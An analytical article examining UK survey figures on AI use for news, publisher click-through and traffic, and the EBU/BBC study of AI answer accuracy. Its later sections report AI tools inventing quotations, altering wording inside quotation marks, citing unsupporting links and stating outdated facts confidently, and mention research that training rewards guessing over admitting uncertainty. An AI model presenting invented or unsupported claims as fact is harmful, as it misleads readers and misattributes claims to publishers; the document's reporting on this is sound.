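| Question | Services on which people saw or heard news, including by chance | Use of AI chatbots for news | Uses of generative AI, with news as one of them | Uses of generative AI, with news as one of them |
| AI search summaries | Unclear, probably mostly left out | Left out | Counted separately | Counted separately |
| Result | 21% in the UK | 4% in the UK, 10% across all markets | 6% on average in six countries | 9% on average in the same six |

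The interviews for the Digital News Report all took place during Ofcom's five months of fieldwork, so a change in people's habits between the two surveys can't explain the difference in their results.

The interviewing method cannot explain the gap either, because it should make the gap smaller. The Reuters Institute surveys only people who are online, and people who are offline hardly ever use AI. The effect is slight in the UK, where the institute puts internet penetration at 95%. If the remaining 5% never use AI, then 4% of the online population is 3.8% of everyone. Members of online survey panels also tend to be better educated than average, and Simon and colleagues found that people with degrees were more likely to get news from AI. Both differences should, if anything, raise the institute's figure, yet it is about a fifth of Ofcom's.

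### From a week to a month

If 5% of adults use AI for news in any one week, the monthly share must be between 5% and about 21%, depending on how many of the same people use it from week to week. If the same people use it every week, the monthly share is also 5%. If a different 5% use it each week, the monthly share is about 21%, because a 30-day month has about 4.29 weeks and 5 × 4.29 is about 21.

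The 5% is only an example, and the actual UK figure is 4%, which gives a monthly share of between 4% and 17%. A simple formula fills in the range:

monthly share = w × (r + 4.29 × (1 − r))

Here w is the weekly share and r is the proportion of each week's users who use AI for news every week. The formula treats everyone else as using it in only one week of the month. With w at 4%, it gives:

- 4% if all of them return every week
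- 7% if three quarters do
- 11% if half do
- 14% if a quarter do
- 17% if nobody does

The gap between the two surveys is 17 percentage points. The longer period accounts for at most 13 of them, and only if nobody in Britain asks a chatbot about the news two weeks in a row. If half of the users return every week, it accounts for between six and seven points, or roughly two fifths of the gap.

Because of rounding, a published 4% could be anything from 3.5% to just under 4.5%, so the upper limit could be as high as 19%. Sampling error might raise it to 21%. Either figure would still be an upper limit that assumes people never come back.

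There is evidence that many do come back. Amy Ross Arguedas, who co-wrote the report, said on the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* that getting news from a chatbot is "quite intentional", because people have to open the chatbot and type something. She added that the habit is concentrated among people who are very interested in news. Worldwide, 18% of the most intensive news consumers use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of those who get news once a day. People who check the news many times a day and already ask a chatbot about it will probably do so again the following week.

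Other evidence suggests more turnover. In mid-2025, Simon and colleagues found that many users of the four most popular AI systems used them only monthly or had used them just once or twice. Use has since become more regular. According to fg-zettelkasten, daily use of AI for any purpose across the six countries rose from 16% to 28% in a year and weekly use reached 51%, so more than half of weekly users now use it every day. But someone who uses Copilot every day at work may ask it about the news only during an election.

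A return rate of about half seems reasonable for the UK, which would make the monthly equivalent of the institute's figure about 11%. This is a guess, but Ofcom could measure the rate by asking the same respondents about both the past week and the past month.

### What people count as news

Most of the remaining ten-point gap probably comes from what people were asked to count as news. Ofcom introduced its broad definition of news in the redesign that raised the reported reach of the BBC and of newspapers by ten points each.

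Those increases give a rough idea of how much the wording could matter. Raising the 11% in the same proportion as the newspaper figure, which rose from 34% to 44%, gives about 14%. Adding ten points instead gives 21%, which matches Ofcom's result. The match is partly luck, since the ten points measure the difference between Ofcom's old and new questions, not between Ofcom's question and the institute's. A ten-point rise is also a much bigger change for a source that starts at 11% than for one that starts at 67%. Still, the longer period and broader wording together could plausibly explain anything from just over half of the gap to nearly all of it.

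In the institute's surveys about AI, respondents say what they used AI for, and getting news is one purpose among many. Simon reports that in 2026, 38% of people had used AI to get information in the past week. In the six countries, 24% had used it to research a topic, 20% to ask for advice and 18% to ask factual questions, but only 9% to get news.

A commuter who asks Gemini whether next week's rail strike will affect her train might describe this as asking a factual question or getting advice, and may not think of it as news at all. Ofcom's questionnaire was about news, so it didn't offer those alternatives, and its broad definition would encourage her to say she used AI for news. If a third of the 18% who asked factual questions were asking about current events, and none of them had also ticked news, the 9% would become 15%. The one-third is invented to illustrate how much a result can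 change when people can put the same conversation under several headings.

The institute is studying this problem too. In late 2025 its researchers held ten in-depth interviews in each of four countries, including the UK, about what people consider news. They plan to publish the results separately.

### Search summaries and the UK's low ranking

The Digital News Report figure leaves out AI search summaries. Mitali Mukherjee, director of the Reuters Institute, said on the institute's podcast that the figure covers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, not the AI mode that people may see in Google.

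This exclusion matters in the UK because so many people see the summaries. The UK comes last of 48 markets for getting news from chatbots, but Simon and colleagues found that 64% of people there had seen an AI-written answer to a search in the past week, the second-highest share of the six countries they studied, after Argentina.

Most of those answers will have had nothing to do with news. Google also turns off AI Overviews for some news searches, especially about breaking stories, and shows publishers' articles instead. The Reuters Institute notes that AI Overviews do appear in the UK for background questions. A search for the latest on a war may therefore return only articles, while a question about how it began may return a summary.

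Even a small share of these people could affect Ofcom's result. If one in ten of the 64% had seen news in a summary and told Ofcom that they had used an AI tool, they would contribute up to six percentage points to the 21%. The true contribution is probably smaller, because people tend to name the search engine instead.

Nielsen, who wrote the AI reports with Simon and Richard Fletcher, reports that more people come across AI-written content in services they were using anyway than deliberately go to a system such as ChatGPT. The Digital News Report figure covers only deliberate use.

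The institute attributes the low UK figure to the way people find news. It says chatbots catch on more for news where people already rely on search engines, social media and aggregators than where they go directly to publishers. The UK has strong broadcasters and newspapers with loyal audiences, so people there have less need of another way to find news. Few people in the UK trust news from chatbots, which may also keep the figure low.

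Ofcom found that 73% of UK adults got news through an online intermediary in a month. This is compatible with the institute's explanation, which compares the UK with other countries. People in the UK can use intermediaries a good deal and still use them less than people in Argentina or South Korea do.

### How many AI users get news from it?

In separate research on media habits, Ofcom found that 54% of UK adults used AI tools in 2025, up from 31%. Dividing the 21% who use AI for news by that 54% gives a rough estimate that 39% of AI users, or about two in five, get news from it.

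Some of the people in the 21% might not be in the 54%, because the two percentages come from separate surveys. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the wider research concerned tools "such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini". Someone who never opens these could truthfully say in that survey that they don't use AI, and say in the news survey that they had seen an AI answer about the Budget on Google.

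The dates also differ, and AI use was rising quickly. Ofcom reported in November 2026 that it had reached two thirds of adults. If 60% of adults already used AI when Critical Research carried out the news interviews, the result would be 35% instead of 39%.

The two figures may also differ in how often people use AI. The 21% covers one month, while the 54% may include people who use AI only a few times a year. Excluding those people would shrink the group of AI users and raise the share who get news from it, so this error works in the opposite direction to the one caused by the dates. The share is plausibly between about 30% and a little over 40%.

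The institute's AI surveys avoid most of these difficulties, because the same respondents answered both questions about the same week. Their results are much lower:

| Year | Used AI in the past week | Used AI for news in the past week | News users as a share of AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18% | 3% | 17% |
| 2025 | 34% | 6% | 18% |
| 2026 | 51% | 9% | 18% |

These are averages for six countries. The last column is calculated from rounded figures, so the 2024 share could be between about 14% and 20%. Still, fewer than one in five weekly AI users get news from it in a given week, while Ofcom's figures imply that two in five AI users do so in a month. A longer period and a broader idea of news would both raise the proportion, as they raise the headline figure.

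### Is use growing?

Use of AI for news is growing worldwide. The institute found a rise of three percentage points in a year in both the Digital News Report and its survey about AI, more than the two points it treats as too small to interpret. In the Digital News Report, the growth came mainly from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe. The largest rise was among people aged 25 to 34, the group in which Ofcom found the highest use in the UK.

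The table above suggests that the use of AI for news has grown in these six countries mainly because more people use AI. The number of AI users has nearly tripled since 2024, while the share of them who get news from it has hardly changed.

The evidence for growth in the UK is weaker. Ofcom has published a single figure, based on five months of interviews, and about 1,080 interviews a month are too few to show a small change. The first and last months would have to differ by about 3.5 percentage points to rule out chance as a likely explanation, or by nearly five after allowing for weighting. Anyone with the individual answers that Ofcom released in May could compare the months if the file includes interview dates, but steady growth of half a point a month would not be detectable.

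The Digital News Report has two UK figures, both 4%. If UK use had grown at the worldwide rate, the second would have been 5.7%, a rise too small for the institute to treat as meaningful under its two-point rule. The unchanged figure is therefore some, but not strong, evidence against growth of that size.

A weekly measure can also miss growth in occasional use. In the earlier case, where half of each week's users return every week, regular users make up 2% of adults, and another 8.6% use AI for news in just one week of the month. If the occasional group grew by a quarter, monthly reach would rise from 10.6% to 12.7%, but the weekly figure would rise only from 4% to 4.5%. Ofcom's monthly question is better suited to detecting such growth, but this will take a second year of data.

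Still, other results make the flat UK figure more credible. The US figure didn't change either, and Ross Arguedas described northern and western Europe as more stagnant. In the survey about AI, Simon and colleagues attributed the rise between 2024 and 2025 mainly to Japan and Argentina, so a large increase in the UK is unlikely.

The flat figure is harder to reconcile with the rise in overall AI use. If news use had grown in proportion to overall use, which Ofcom found rose from 31% to 54%, the institute's 4% would have become about 7%, a rise large enough for it to detect. Perhaps recent AI users are less interested in news than early ones. That would fit the finding that chatbot use for news is concentrated among the keenest news followers, who may have been among the first to try chatbots. If so, further growth in AI use would add fewer news users than the six-country pattern suggests.

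People could be getting more news from search summaries without any of these figures changing. But the summaries were already common in 2025, when 54% of respondents in six countries had seen one in the past week. Simon gives 57% for 2026, and part of that small rise may come from a different mix of countries. Neither percentage is specific to news, so they don't measure whether the summaries people see are now more often about current events.

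Many more people now use AI, so its use for news in the UK has probably grown since the winter of 2025–26. For the year before that, the only repeated UK measurement shows no increase in weekly use of chatbots for news, and Ofcom's 21% is no reason to reject that result.

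## What do people use AI tools for, and do they go on to the original reporting?

Ofcom's 21% includes both people who use an AI tool instead of a news bulletin and people who use one in addition to it. A man who asks Copilot for the morning's headlines is counted, and so is a woman who watches a Budget report on the BBC and then asks ChatGPT what fiscal drag means.

In 45 of the markets in its Digital News Report 2026, the Reuters Institute asked people who use chatbots for news what they do with them.

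| Use of chatbots for news | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Asking follow-up questions about the news | 42% |
| Getting the latest news | 35% |
| Summarising news | 34% |
| Assessing how reliable a news source is | 33% |
| Making news easier to understand | 30% |

These shares add up to 174%, so people typically use chatbots for news in more than one way. Of these uses, only getting the latest news closely resembles opening a news app. People who ask a follow-up question already know about the story, often from somewhere else, and people who ask whether a website is reliable are checking news they have already found. If the 35% applied to the one in five UK adults who use AI for news in Ofcom's survey, about 7% of UK adults would have asked an AI tool for the latest news in the past month. This estimate is rough because Ofcom's broader definition of news probably includes more casual users.

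Asking follow-up questions was the most common use of AI for news in 33 of the 45 markets. People most often asked for summaries in the UK and Canada, for the latest news in Taiwan and South Korea, where many are used to news aggregators, and for help making the news easier to understand in Austria.

The UK ranking is uncertain because it rests on around 80 people. The institute surveys about 2,000 people in each market, and only 4% of those in the UK use chatbots for news. In a group that small, a figure of 40% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so summaries may not rank first. Ofcom's sample includes roughly 1,100 people who use AI for news, and asking them what they use it for would give a much more reliable answer.

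When the institute asked why people use chatbots for news, 42% said they wanted more depth or explanation and 39% said it was faster than other sources. Chatbots were also used to summarise complicated stories (36%), bring together reports from different outlets (35%) and translate news into the user's preferred language (33%). Only 24% said a chatbot was the first place they went for most things, so most users don't seem to get news this way just because they use AI for everything else.

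### AI and the May 2026 elections

Ofcom finished its main news interviews in March, before the May elections. Immediately after the vote, it ran a separate survey in Scotland, Wales and the parts of England that had held local or mayoral elections. Ofcom's *Podcasts, pay-TV and public service broadcasting* (2026) reports that, among people who were aware of the elections, 62% had seen news about them on television and only a third had seen news or information about them online. Fifteen per cent had used radio or podcasts, and 13% had used newspapers.

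Ofcom gave no separate figure for AI tools in that summary. They presumably count as online sources, so at most about a third of these people could have used one for election news.

Louise Luxton and colleagues at the University of Strathclyde found that about 10% of their respondents had used AI to research parties, candidates or policies, or to check political claims, in the Scottish election. A quarter of 25 to 34-year-olds had used AI often or very often for information about the election, compared with 16% of those aged 16 to 24. AI use was also higher among 25 to 34s in Ofcom's main survey. Overall, 7% of the Strathclyde respondents said a chatbot had helped them decide how to vote, rising to 13% among 16 to 24s.

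A poll for the think tank Demos produced a higher figure. One in five people had used an AI service to find out about the elections, Lepper (2026) reported on the trade site LocalGov. This doesn't independently support Ofcom's 21%, because the two figures measure different things. Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation* reports that the polling company interviewed 2,005 adults online in the week before the vote. The poll's list of AI services included Google's AI Overviews, and "information" could include where to find a polling station. The Demos figure is also hard to reconcile with Ofcom's election survey, because it would mean about three in five of the people who saw election news online had used AI.

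### Why publishers depend on click-through

Click-through means following a link from an intermediary to the publisher's page. Advertisers pay publishers for adverts that people see or click on, so a page that nobody opens earns no advertising money. Subscriptions also depend on visits, because few people pay for a title they have never read. A casual visitor may sign up for a newsletter and eventually subscribe.

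Suppose a local newspaper spends a month investigating a care home and an AI tool summarises its findings in four sentences. If someone reads only the summary, the newspaper can't show them adverts or persuade them to subscribe, so it earns nothing from that reader unless it has sold the AI company a licence.

### Four in a hundred or four in ten?

The Reuters Institute found that, across 27 markets, 4% of respondents always or often click through from AI chatbots to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media.

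The institute calculated the 4% from all respondents, including the large majority who don't use chatbots for news, so it doesn't mean that 96% of chatbot users rarely or never look at the source. Only 9% of people in these markets use chatbots for news, so the equivalent share among those users is 4 ÷ 9, or about 44%.

The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* shows how the misunderstanding can arise. One of its key points puts the 44% of active users who trust AI-generated news beside the 4% who regularly click through, as though both were percentages of the same group. The article gives the correct base further down, but under the heading "Almost nobody clicks through to original sources".

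Both figures are rounded, so the true share among users could be as low as 37% (3.5 ÷ 9.5) or as high as 53% (4.5 ÷ 8.5). The same calculation for the UK and South Korea gives very different results:

| | Always or often click through, share of all respondents | Use chatbots for news | Share of users who always or often click through | Range allowed by rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 markets | 4% | 9% | 44% | 37% to 53% |
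| UK | 1% | 4% | 25% | 11% to 43% |
| South Korea | 8% | 14% | 57% | 52% to 63% |

The UK's 1% is therefore a share of everyone surveyed, or about 20 people out of roughly 2,000. About 80 of those 2,000 use chatbots for news, so the best estimate is that one in four chatbot users opens the original article, not one in a hundred. Because the percentages are rounded, the share could be anywhere from about one in nine to more than two in five, and sampling error widens the range further. British users may well click less than average, but the figures are too coarse to show by how much.

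Far more people use search engines than chatbots for news, so the gap between 4% for chatbots and 19% for search doesn't show that chatbot users are less willing to click. If more than about 43% of respondents used search engines for news, the share of search users who regularly click through would be lower than the 44% for chatbot users. The institute attributes the gap largely to the small number of people who use chatbots for news.

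Among people who click through, chatbot users are less likely to want more detail (51%) than search users (59%) or social media users (60%). They are more likely to be checking the news (44%) or finding out about the source (43%). This suggests that chatbot answers often satisfy people's curiosity but leave some doubt about whether the information is right.

### How much traffic do chatbots send?

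All of these click-through figures are self-reported. Amy Ross Arguedas cautioned in the Reuters Institute's *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026) that people may misremember their clicks or give the answer that seems more socially desirable. Checking the original source sounds conscientious, so the true shares are probably lower.

Traffic data show that chatbots send few visitors to news sites. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Referral Traffic To Publishers Remains Minimal* reports Similarweb's estimates for 14 leading news publishers in the early months of ChatGPT's web search. Visits from ChatGPT rose from about 435,000 in August to 3.5 million in January, but still made up less than 0.1% of the sites' total.

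Digiday reported at the end of 2025 that ChatGPT referrals had nearly doubled during the year but were still a very small share of publishers' traffic. Chartbeat, which measures traffic on its clients' websites, found a rise of more than 200% in a year. It still put all chatbots together at less than 1% of page views, according to Briefly's *AI sources like ChatGPT account for less than 1% of publishers' pageviews*.

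These results are compatible with four in ten chatbot users clicking through regularly, because surveys count people while traffic companies count visits. Someone who asks ChatGPT one news question a week and always opens the source belongs to the 4%, but adds only one page view a week. Someone who reads a newspaper's website over breakfast might add 50. Some people probably also over-report how often they click through, but the low traffic figures don't prove it.

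Referrals also depend on how an AI company displays its links. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI made links to brands more prominent in ChatGPT's answers, and referrals nearly tripled, according to Similarweb's *ChatGPT Referral Traffic Near Triples Overnight*. The finding covers brands in general, and news publishers may have gained less. If their chatbot traffic did triple, its share would rise from just under 1% to just under 3%.

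Visitors from chatbots may be more valuable to publishers than other visitors. Microsoft Clarity's *AI Traffic Converts at 3x the Rate of Other Channels* analysed more than 1,200 publisher and news sites over eight months. It found that AI traffic "converts" at three times the rate of other traffic, meaning that more visits lead to an action the site's owner wants, such as signing up or subscribing. Microsoft makes Copilot, so it has an interest in showing that AI traffic is valuable. Even if the finding holds for subscriptions, if 1% of visits come from AI tools, they would bring in only about 3% of new subscribers.

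### What happens when Google answers the question

Publishers have more to lose from changes in Google search. Page views from Google Search fell by 34% between December 2024 and December 2025, according to Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI's impact is complicated*. Chartbeat's breakdown by site size shows that search traffic fell by 60% for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day and by 22% for those with more than 100,000.

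AI search summaries are an obvious possible cause, but probably not the only one. Page views from Google Discover, a feed that shows people stories without them searching, fell by 16% over the same period, and summaries above search results can't directly explain that drop.

In the year after Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, the share of news searches that ended without a click to a news site rose from 56% to nearly 69%, according to Similarweb data reported in *ChatGPT referrals to news sites are growing* (Perez, 2025). The share that led to a news site therefore fell by roughly 30%, from 44% to about 31%.

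Çıtak (2025), in *ChatGPT referrals can’t save publishers from AI search*, attributed a "massive traffic loss" to AI Overviews. A before-and-after comparison can't show this by itself, because other things changed during the year, including the stories people searched for. More than half of news searches ended without a click to a news site even before AI Overviews launched. The summaries also can't explain losses on the breaking-news searches for which Google turns them off.

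Evidence from the UK comes from a study by the AOP, a trade body for online publishers. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, wrote that referral traffic to leading UK publishers had fallen by an average of 7.1% in the first half of 2025. For the same study, Ipsos surveyed a nationally representative sample about how they respond to AI answers. It found that an AI Overview made people 18% less likely to click through to a source. The share who would click on at least one link was:

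- 26% of ChatGPT users, for links to media sites
- 34% of people using Google search with an AI Overview
- 37% of people using Google's AI Mode, which answers in a chat-like format

Comparing searches with and without an Overview isolates the effect of the summary better than a year's traffic data can. If the 18% is a relative fall, about 41% would have clicked without the Overview. But the figures for individual services describe what people said they would do, and the AOP represents companies that want to show they are losing readers to AI. ChatGPT's 26% is close to the one in four calculated earlier for UK chatbot users only by coincidence, because that estimate covers people who click often, while the AOP's figure measures willingness to click on at least one link.

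According to The Decoder, Google argued in a legal dispute over false claims in AI Overviews that people can check the sources, as they can with ordinary search results. Some people do check. A third of people in the AOP study said they would click on at least one source, and many chatbot users who click through do so to verify what they have read. The Decoder therefore overstates its case when it replies that people don't check. Still, if most people don't click, the option to check sources gives readers limited protection and publishers little reassurance.

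Direct visits and clicks between pages on the same site are partly making up for some publishers' lost search traffic, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) reports that clicks within a site rose from about 38% of page views in 2024 to 41% from November 2025, but this share may have risen partly because search traffic fell. For example, if Google Search supplied 20 of every 100 page views and that traffic fell by 34%, the total would drop to 93.2, and the same 38 internal page views would make up 41% of it. Traffic from emails, apps and messages is better evidence of new readership, because its share rose from 7% to 10%, more than this effect would produce.

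### Do AI tools replace visits or add to them?

Whether a publisher loses a visit to a chatbot depends on what the user would have done without it. The woman who asked about fiscal drag after watching the BBC might not have looked it up at all. In that case no publisher lost a visit, and one gained a reader if she followed a link. If she would have searched Google and opened a newspaper's explainer instead, that newspaper lost a visit.

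Similarweb estimates that about 31 in every 100 news searches lead to a visit to a news site. If half of all news questions put to chatbots replace a search, publishers lose about 16 visits for every 100 questions, and chatbots would have to send at least that many back to make up the loss. If the 26% of ChatGPT users who told Ipsos they would click did so every time, that would be more than enough. Actual clicks are probably much rarer, and publishers lose more visits when people ask a chatbot instead of opening a news app.

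People who use chatbots for news are keener on news than average. They already visit publishers often, and many use chatbots to explore stories further, so much of their use probably adds to their reading. At least three-quarters of the people in Ofcom's 21% also use a broadcaster or publisher in a month, but they may do so less often than before. Someone who used to open five articles a day and now opens three, because Gemini summarises the rest, would still count as a reader in Ofcom's survey. Keen readers are also the most likely to subscribe, so publishers have more to lose when they read less.

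Chatbots in the UK probably add to people's news more often than they replace it, though the popularity of AI summaries makes this less certain than it looks from the worldwide figures. The evidence that people are visiting publishers less is stronger for Google search, where a summary appears just when someone might have clicked on an article. If Ofcom's 21% mostly excludes the use of those summaries, it also excludes much of the AI use that affects publishers' income.

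## How do AI tools answer questions about the news, and how often are they wrong?

An AI tool can answer a question about the news from memory or by searching the web. Its memory is what its language model, a program that predicts text, learned from the documents its developer trained it on. That training usually ends months before anyone asks the question, so news generally requires a search. In 2025 the BBC asked four AI tools why Birmingham's bin workers had gone on strike. That question and others like it appear in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, produced with the BBC.

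### From question to answer

An AI tool's first step is to determine whether to search the web. A model that answers from memory has no information about a strike that began after its training ended, and it presents old facts as current. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all told testers that Francis was the current Pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Searching doesn't always prevent this error. The Copilot answer that named Francis as the current Pope also cited the Dutch Wikipedia article on him and gave the date of his death.

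If the tool searches, it turns the question into one or more queries, such as "Birmingham bin strike reason", and sends them to a search index. The results may be out of date. When the BBC asked Copilot about bird flu, Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article and said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

The tool can then use only the pages it can read. Publishers can tell AI companies' crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages, to stay away, and many put articles behind a paywall. If the best account of the strike is in a newspaper that does either, the answer will rely on other sources, which may be poor, and the user has no way of knowing what is missing. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would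 handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

The tool picks out seemingly relevant passages from the pages it has. It can misjudge what kind of text they come from. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, the answer presented jokes from a satirical radio segment as reporting. The Finnish broadcaster Yle also found that AI tools often combined articles published at different times, so a tool could merge an early report on the bin strike and one from weeks later into a single muddled account.

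Next the model writes the answer, predicting each word from the question, the passages and the words it has already produced. Because it composes new sentences, it can change the wording even inside quotation marks. Sharon Graham, general secretary of the Unite union, spoke to the BBC of "savage pay cuts", but Perplexity's answer about the strike quoted her as saying "drastic pay reductions". The answer also included two other quotations, one credited to the union and one to the council, that the BBC could not find anywhere.

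Finally, the tool attaches links, which can lead to the wrong source. Gemini's answer about Musk credited Radio France but linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. Readers who didn't follow the link might have blamed Radio France for the claim.

A tool could decline to answer at any of these steps, and some used to. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* records that Gemini often declined to answer questions about the July 2024 general election before the vote. By mid-2025 refusals had almost disappeared, and the EBU counted only 17 among 3,113 questions. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that chatbots failed to respond to 31% of its prompts in August 2024 and to none a year later, after web search had become standard. It argued that they had become more likely to repeat falsehoods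 during breaking news, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Researchers at OpenAI have suggested that models lack caution partly because the usual ways of training and testing them reward a guess more than an admission of uncertainty.

AI search summaries are produced in similar steps, except that Google decides whether to show one. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending US searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and got a summary for 13.7% of them. Summaries appeared for 73% of searches beginning with "why" but only 7.5% of searches about politics.

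### Which publishers appear in the answers

A publisher's chances of appearing in an answer depend partly on search ranking, because the tool can use only what its search returns. But Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the sites cited in Google's AI Overviews were missing from the first page of ordinary results for the same search. The cited sites were also the more credible group, averaging 0.73 against 0.61 on a 0-to-1 scale combining several sets of expert and public ratings.

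Licensing and blocking seem to matter more for chatbots. In a study for the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a UK think tank, Roa Powell and Carsten Jung put 100 made-up UK news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, and recorded which publishers the answers cited. *Revealed*, IPPR's January 2026 announcement of the results, reports that the BBC did not appear in any answer from ChatGPT or Gemini. But it appeared in 52.5% of answers from AI Overviews and 36% of those from Perplexity, according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*. ChatGPT cited the Guardian in 58% of its answers and the Telegraph in 4%.

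The Guardian has licensed its journalism to OpenAI, while the BBC blocks AI companies' crawlers, which probably explains much of the difference between them in ChatGPT. It doesn't explain why Gemini and AI Overviews differ, since Google makes both. That is probably because AI Overviews uses the same index as ordinary search. When Xu and colleagues did their research, a publisher could keep its pages out of the summaries only by using controls that also affected how it appeared in normal results, which would have been hard for the BBC to accept.

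Perplexity is harder to explain because the BBC blocks its crawlers too, as Tobitt (2026) pointed out in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*. It may have obtained the text through another company's search index or from copies on other sites. Blocking crawlers doesn't guarantee that a publisher stays out of the answers.

The percentages are rough because they come from only 100 queries. The Guardian's 58% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and a publisher that appears in none of 100 answers could still appear in as many as 3% of all such answers. The 52.5% can't be a share of 100 answers, so Google presumably showed a summary for only some of the queries. Even allowing for errors of this size, the BBC is not a regular source for ChatGPT.

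IPPR also found that a single brand received 34% of the news citations on each tool, on average. To compare this with other routes to news, Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, used the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, a standard measure of how far a few firms dominate a market. It adds up the squares of the market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A brand with 34% of citations contributes 0.34², or about 0.116, on its own, which is more than the 0.10 that ten brands with equal shares would give together. Nielsen's calculations put AI tools well above other ways of finding news on this measure of concentration.

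In the American study, Xu and colleagues found that AI Overviews drew on a wider range of websites than ordinary search results did. The five most-cited websites received 20% of the citations in AI Overviews, compared with 47% of the links on first pages of ordinary results. But just over half of the searches concerned sport, and the study counted every kind of website, including YouTube and Wikipedia, while IPPR counted only citations of journalism. Both findings can be true, because a summary can cite many websites and still depend on one or two publishers for its news.

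Ofcom found that 21% of UK adults use AI for news. Most use ChatGPT, so the BBC's absence there affects many of them. They may still read facts that BBC reporters uncovered if another outlet repeated them, but they won't see the BBC's name.

### The BBC and EBU study

The EBU study remains the largest test of AI tools on general news questions that is relevant to the UK. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public service broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. 271 journalists scored the 2,709 usable answers.

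The journalists checked each answer's accuracy and sourcing, and whether it separated opinion from fact, wrongly attributed opinions to a broadcaster, and gave enough context. For each criterion, they could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". A significant accuracy issue was one that could materially mislead a reader. For example, Gemini wrote that a new law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, when the law banned selling and supplying them.

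Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, and 81% had a problem of some kind. The first two rows of the table give the study's published percentages, and the others are calculated from the counts in its appendix.

| Share of answers with a significant problem | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
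| General factual accuracy | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Quotations (only answers containing any) | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |

Most of Gemini's 76% comes from sourcing problems, which include missing links and links that don't support the text, so the figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of its answers were false. Gemini had the lowest error rate of the four tools on general factual accuracy.

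The same caution applies to the 45%, which would have been about 34% without Gemini. A better figure for how often the tools were wrong is 20%, the share of answers with significant inaccuracies, including inaccurate quotations. Sourcing still matters, because a reader with no working link can't tell which answers to doubt. Checking is slow even with links, and some of the journalists needed several hours for a single answer.

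The topic made a large difference. Leaving sourcing aside, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% of those about the death toll in the Myanmar earthquake and 48% of those about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The tools were fairly reliable on facts that don't change, but often had problems with numbers that had risen from day to day, even after news coverage had slowed.

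The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Among answers that BBC journalists judged, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 in that test to 37% of 237 in the second. That fall is too large to put down to chance, but the share with a significant accuracy problem fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance. The second test may also have been slightly easier, because the organisers had to choose the questions further in advance and so included fewer developing stories.

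### Was it a fair test?

The broadcasters had an interest in the result. They compete with AI tools for audiences, and in the same report they ask for more control over how AI companies use their work and for regulators to consider stepping in. They also chose the questions, but there is little sign that they chose them unfairly. The questions came from real searches by their audiences, and none was a trick question. The organisers picked the ones that the most broadcasters had published something about, regardless of difficulty.

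Using journalists as judges is a more serious concern. The organisers hid the tools' names, but every journalist knew that a machine had written the answers. Journalists also notice things that other readers would overlook. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected when ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", because the source had suggested he lacked "preparation". The objection is reasonable, but many readers would think the two words meant roughly the same thing. Project teams did recheck every problem that journalists had marked as significant, which should have removed the least reasonable complaints.

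The wording of the prompts may have inflated the sourcing problems. Each prompt began with an instruction such as "Use BBC News sources where possible", which ordinary users rarely add. That instruction could have encouraged Gemini in particular to write "according to" a broadcaster without having a page to link to.

Most people use the free versions, but paid versions might give better answers. The BBC's earlier test used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and found more problems overall than the later test of free versions. But the models in the earlier test were six months older, so the comparison doesn't rule out that paid versions are better.

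Some design choices will have made the tools look better in the test than they are in daily use. For example, broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers let them in for the test, so the tools could read reporting they usually can't.

The biggest weakness is that nobody applied the same test to people. If the organisers had mixed in several hundred answers written by journalists to a deadline, without telling the judges which were which, the judges would surely have found faults in those too, perhaps in 10% or 25% of them. The EBU accepts that all media organisations make occasional errors of this kind, but argues that they have procedures for correcting them. That is a fair point about accountability, but without a comparison group, the 45% figure doesn't measure how much worse AI tools are than the alternatives.

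### Newer models, newer tests

The EBU study tested a version of ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, that OpenAI had replaced before the report came out in October 2025. The people Ofcom interviewed that winter were mostly using something newer. The EBU does not appear to have repeated the study in 2026, but other organisations have run their own tests.

NPR, the American public radio network, ran the most useful of these with NewsGuard in July 2026, and the only one to include a comparison with ordinary search. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

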